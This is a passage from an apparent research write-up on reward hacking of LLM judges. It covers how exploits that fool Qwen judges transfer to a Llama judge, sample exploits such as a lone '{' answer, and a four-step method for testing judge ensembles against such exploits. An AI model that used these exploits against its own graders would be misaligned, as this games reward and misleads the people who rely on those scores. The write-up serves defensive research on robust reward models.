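Answers that fooled the smallest Qwen judge mostly failed to fool the Llama judge, while those that fooled the larger Qwen judges sometimes worked on it too. That fits the finding that more accurate models share more errors, though the results for the 7-billion-parameter judge include some correct answers that Wang's checking program had misread. The Llama judge was not robust despite the low transfer, since policies that Wang trained directly against it reached 0.80 and 0.83 on the same scale. Adding the Llama judge to a Qwen judge would block many of the Qwen judge's exploits, but a policy might still find answers that fool both.

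How well exploits transfer between models also depends on how the tester found them. The exploits that Bukharin and colleagues found barely transferred, but their search rewarded disagreement with a second model, so it favoured exploits that fool only one model. Exploits from ordinary training may transfer more.

A tester can collect what is needed in four steps:

1. Have all members score the same pool of answers, and put their scores on a common scale.
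2. Add every exploit from each member's solo test to the pool, along with the best ordinary answers to the same prompts, and have every member score those too.
3. Apply the planned combination rule to the scores, and note which exploits still beat the ordinary answers.
4. Search against the combination itself.

The third step can also help to choose the rule. In the example at the start, suppose another bad answer scores 5 with A, 4 with B and 0 with C and D. Its mean, 2.25, is higher than the good answer's, but its minimum, 0, is not.

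Shared scores would also allow a forecast based on exposure, like that of Lyu and colleagues. Suppose two judges each accept an answer consisting only of "{" on 60% of problems, and the answer earns a reward only if both accept it. It earns a reward on 36% of problems if the judges' errors are independent, and on 60% if they fail on the same problems. Separate acceptance rates can't distinguish these cases. Nobody seems to have tested such a forecast for an ensemble.

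The search in the fourth step is necessary because the exploits found against single models may not include the ensemble's worst one, such as the plausible wrong answer in the first table. Best-of-n needs almost no extra computation, because the pool already has scores from every member. An adversarial search needs a different objective from the one Bukharin and colleagues used. It should look for answers that all members score highly and an outside judge scores low.

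A trial run against the ensemble can reveal exploits that pools and searches miss. It generates no more answers than a run against a single member, although every member has to score them. A developer who can do only one such run should therefore train against the ensemble rather than a single member. If the run fails, each member's separate scores for the policy's answers will show which members need repair.
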